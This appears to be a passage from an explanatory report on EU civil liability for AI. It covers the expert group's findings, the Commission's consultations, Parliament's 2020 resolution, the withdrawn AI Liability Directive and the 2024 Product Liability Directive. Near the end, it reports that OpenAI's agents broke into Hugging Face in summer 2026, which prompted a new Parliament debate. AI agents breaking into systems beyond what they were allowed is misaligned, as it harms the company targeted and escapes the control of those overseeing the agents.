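The experts' example of a careful hospital whose robot injures a patient shows what difference this makes. The malfunction was not caused by the robot's condition on delivery. Strict liability would probably not cover a stationary robot under either the experts' scheme or the Commission's options, so without vicarious liability the patient has to rely on fault or a defect. Easing the burden of proving fault, as the Commission was considering, would not help her, because even if the law reversed the burden completely, the hospital could win by showing that it had been careful.

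She cannot use the directive against the hospital either. The Court of Justice confirmed this in a case about a hospital bed that burned a patient during surgery, as the European Commission had reported in 2018. The robot's producer could argue that the defect arose after delivery. Under finding 14, that defence would fail only if the producer still controlled the updates. Under finding 18, the hospital would have to pay if it would have been liable for a comparable mistake by a surgeon.

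The patient's contract with the hospital may not help her either. The experts observed that liability for harm from autonomous healthcare applications is usually fault-based, in contract as well as in tort, so their scheme depends heavily on finding 18 to protect her.

Vicarious liability would also help the patient in another of their examples, in which nobody can establish whether the surgeon guiding a robot or the robot itself cut an artery. In some countries the patient could lose because she cannot prove either cause. If the hospital had to answer for both, it would be liable in either case.

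National legislators could have closed this gap themselves, since the directive allows them to impose strict liability on service providers such as hospitals. The Commission said that healthcare "may deserve additional considerations" but did not say what they were. Its liability chapter mentions surgical robots only once, listing them with automatic lawnmowers as products that people are entitled to expect to be safe.

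## The 2020 consultation and the laws that followed

In its liability report of 19 February 2020, the Commission asked for views on strict liability, compulsory insurance and the burden of proof. It opened a public consultation on the White Paper the same day and later extended the deadline to 14 June, but the consultation questionnaire did not mention any of these three topics.

### What the Commission asked

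The European Commission's questionnaire, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, had three sections. Its two questions on liability, both very general, came at the end of the third.

| What the Commission raised in the liability report | Closest question in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for operating AI with a "specific risk profile" | Should national liability rules change for AI: for all applications, for specific ones, or not at all? |
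| Compulsory insurance for those operators | None |
| Easing or reversing the burden of proof in national law | The same question about national rules |
| Software, later changes to products and easier proof under the Product Liability Directive | Should the directive change to cover the risks of certain AI applications better? |

Respondents could add a comment of up to 500 characters to each answer, or upload a paper. In another section, they could rate how worried they were that AI might make compensation harder to obtain, and how important they found "clear liability and safety rules".

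The European Commission was more specific about safety. It asked whether the law should require a new risk assessment for products that change significantly during their lifetime, an idea from the safety chapter of the liability report. It could have asked an equally specific question about the burden of proof.

### What the answers show

The Commission received over 1,250 contributions, including 1,215 completed questionnaires and separate position papers. The respondents included 406 citizens, 352 companies and business associations, and 160 civil-society organisations, of which only nine were consumer organisations.

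*Commission* (Wahl, 2020), a notice on the legal news site eucrim, gave the main results on liability. It reported that 60.7% of respondents favoured revising the Product Liability Directive and 47% favoured adapting national liability rules for all AI applications. A further 16% wanted to adapt national rules only for specific applications, so 63% wanted some change to national law. These percentages are shares of those who answered each question. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought.

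The answers are even weaker evidence of what respondents thought of the experts' proposals. Someone who wanted strict liability for delivery robots and someone who wanted a cap on damages could both have answered that national rules should change. The choice between "all" and "specific" applications doesn't help much either. The experts wanted strict liability for a few technologies and easier proof for others, so a respondent who agreed with them on everything would probably have ticked "all", while one who agreed only about strict liability would have ticked "specific". The question was also leading, since it asked whether to adapt the rules to ensure "proper compensation" and a "fair allocation of liability".

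In its position paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for the technology industry, saw "little to no gaps" in the law on safety and liability, because existing rules already applied to AI as to any other technology. Yet it accepted that guidance and "possible strict liability measures in specific high-risk cases" could reinforce those rules, though it did not specify which cases. It also wanted risk assessments to consider how likely harm is as well as how severe, which is close to the experts' own test. Industry's most general position was therefore closer to the experts' main proposal than the phrase "little to no gaps" suggests.

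Christiane Wendehorst, who had served on the New Technologies Formation, responded to the consultation with Marc Clément and Paul Craig. Their *Response to the European Commission’s Public Consultation on the AI White Paper* (University of Vienna, 2020) distinguished "physical" risks, such as injury and property damage, from "social" ones, such as discrimination and manipulation. For physical risks, they recommended fully adjusting the existing legal frameworks. For social risks, they wanted general principles, a list of banned practices and a fuller set of rules for defined high-risk applications. This distinction helps explain why the Commission could treat recruitment software as high-risk in the White Paper without making it a candidate for strict liability.

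The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* supported placing each obligation on whoever can best address the risk, but warned that situations could become complex when a third party builds an AI system into its own product or the system keeps receiving updates. The experts had proposed joint liability for some such arrangements, but the Commission had not asked about this.

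### Parliament takes up operator liability

The European Parliament went much further than the Commission had. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution asking for a law on civil liability for AI and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It used the experts' distinction between frontend and backend operators and defined both by their control over the risk. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they could show they were not at fault.

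Parliament also filled in details that the experts had left open. It proposed limiting compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. An annex would list the systems that counted as high-risk, which would have partly answered Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that nobody could tell in advance where strict liability applied. Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI, three years after asking the Commission to consider it.

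### A second consultation and three options

The Commission held another consultation from October 2021 to January 2022, on liability alone and with questions about specific measures. It received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially smaller ones, were more open to easing the burden of proof but opposed reversing it completely.

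National governments' positions were less clear. Those that took part were divided, and at a workshop for the rest, most could neither support nor oppose the initiative. The European Commission suspected that they did not want to commit themselves before negotiating an actual proposal.

In its September 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission compared three options. The first would ease the burden of proof for claims involving AI. The second would add strict liability for uses with a "specific risk-profile", possibly with compulsory insurance. The third would ease the burden of proof at once and review the case for strict liability and insurance later. These options addressed almost the same questions as in 2020 and repeated the phrase "specific risk-profile", which the liability report had attributed to the experts.

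The Commission preferred the third option. It wanted to see how technology, regulation and court decisions developed before deciding whether to go further. This was somewhat reasonable, since there were still no court cases to learn from. But the experts had warned that waiting also has a drawback, because uncertainty about liability discourages innovation.

The Commission based its case for acting largely on the same concern about uncertainty. It expected some countries to adapt their laws and others to leave the matter to judges, so companies selling across borders would face different rules on proof. It estimated that the AI markets affected by this uncertainty would grow from €1.7–5 billion in 2021 to €10.2–21.3 billion in 2025. The Commission called this an almost seven- to tenfold increase, although its figures give a four- to sixfold one. It conceded that the estimates indicated only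 an order of magnitude and did not measure the economic harm.

The experts' ideas also reached the impact assessment indirectly. The European Commission relied heavily on a November 2020 comparative study by Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Mark Geistfeld for its account of how fault-based and strict liability work in different countries. Karner and Koch had been members of the New Technologies Formation. The study supplied, for example, the reason usually given for strict liability, which is that the liable person benefits from exposing the public to a risk. This was also the experts' main principle.

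### The proposed AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives meant to work together. One would replace the Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would cover what product liability does not: claims based on fault, claims against operators and users, harm from services, losses suffered by businesses, and harm such as discrimination.

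The AI Liability Directive contained no strict liability, but two of its rules closely resemble the experts' findings on proof. First, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and if they refused, it would presume that they had breached the relevant duty of care. Second, if a victim proved a breach, the court would presume that it had affected the AI system, as long as this was reasonably likely. This second presumption would apply only if the duty was directly intended to prevent the damage that had occurred, a condition that the experts had attached to finding 24 and the Commission had dropped in 2020.

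In other respects the proposal gave victims less than the experts had wanted. The pedestrian injured by a retailer's delivery robot would still have had to prove a particular breach, such as a missed update, before any presumption helped her. She could not have relied on the combined likelihood of several causes, and she could have demanded the robot's records under the proposal only if the robot counted as high-risk. The proposal would not have helped the patient whose hospital had taken every care with its surgical robot, because the hospital was not at fault.

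### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted the other proposal as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on 23 October 2024. The directive resolves most of the product-liability questions that the Commission had left open in 2020.

| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Disputed | Yes, including AI systems and cloud software |
| Defects after sale | Producer can argue the defect arose later | No such defence for updates, or missing safety updates, within the producer's control |
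| Access to evidence | Left to national law | Courts can order disclosure |
| Proof of defect and causation | Victim proves both | Victim proves both, but courts presume them in defined cases |
| Loss of data | Not covered | Covered, unless the data are for professional use |
| Undiscoverable defects | Defence, which countries may exclude | Defence, which countries may still exclude or restrict |

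The rule on software does not cover free and open-source programs developed or supplied outside a business. A business that substantially modifies another company's product and offers it again may itself be liable as a manufacturer, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small software companies. The directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property damage.

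The directive's rules on proof are close to finding 15. A court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. It must also presume a defect if the producer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

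The new directive partly meets Bertolini and Episcopo's objection about the cost of interpreting a producer's raw data. Where appropriate and proportionate, courts must be able to order a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, this may require companies to compile or classify evidence specially. The experts had wanted producers to be obliged to record data, but the directive does not require this. The AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI safety, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but mainly to help providers, users and authorities monitor them.

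The final version of the development risk defence differs from what the experts had wanted. In 2022 the European Commission was considering a clarification that would have kept producers liable for undiscoverable defects in "products designed with limited predictability". This clarification was very close to the experts' narrower argument about machines that keep learning after sale. The final directive keeps the defence without that exception and lets each country decide whether to exclude the defence. Reed Smith found that Finland would keep its full exclusion and Hungary its restriction for medicines, while Germany would keep the defence except for genetically engineered products.

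In the surgical robot example, the patient can now point to an obvious malfunction and have the court presume a defect. The producer can no longer avoid liability by showing that an update it controlled introduced the fault after delivery. But if nobody could have discovered the defect, the producer will still win in most countries, though it would lose in Finland.

### When and where the new rules apply

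The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December", which left out products launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to "after 8 December". The 1985 directive still governs older products, so courts will apply both directives for years.

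Countries had until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and many were slow to prepare. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had published drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria published a draft later that month, but Januschewsky found that by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

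National differences are already appearing in the rules on proof. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, but Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to show "excessive difficulties". Bertolini and Episcopo had predicted this kind of divergence when they criticised the experts' similar test of disproportionate difficulty. Courts may have to decide whether the two countries' versions are lawful.

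### The withdrawal and the renewed debate

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The withdrawal also ended the planned review of strict liability and insurance. Fault-based claims against the operators and users of AI therefore still depend on national law, as they did when the experts wrote their report.

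Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to also cover AI testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members who saw gaps in the law. Voss, a German conservative, had drafted Parliament's 2020 resolution.

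The new Product Liability Directive would be little use in a case like Hugging Face's. It compensates only natural persons, so a company that suffers a break-in has no claim. A model still being tested may also not have reached the market. Such a company would have to rely mainly on national fault-based liability, with its usual burden of proof.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered in the debate that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, but Stanciuc noted that parts of it are not yet in force. The Act may prevent some accidents, and authorities can fine companies that break it, but it gives victims no right to compensation.
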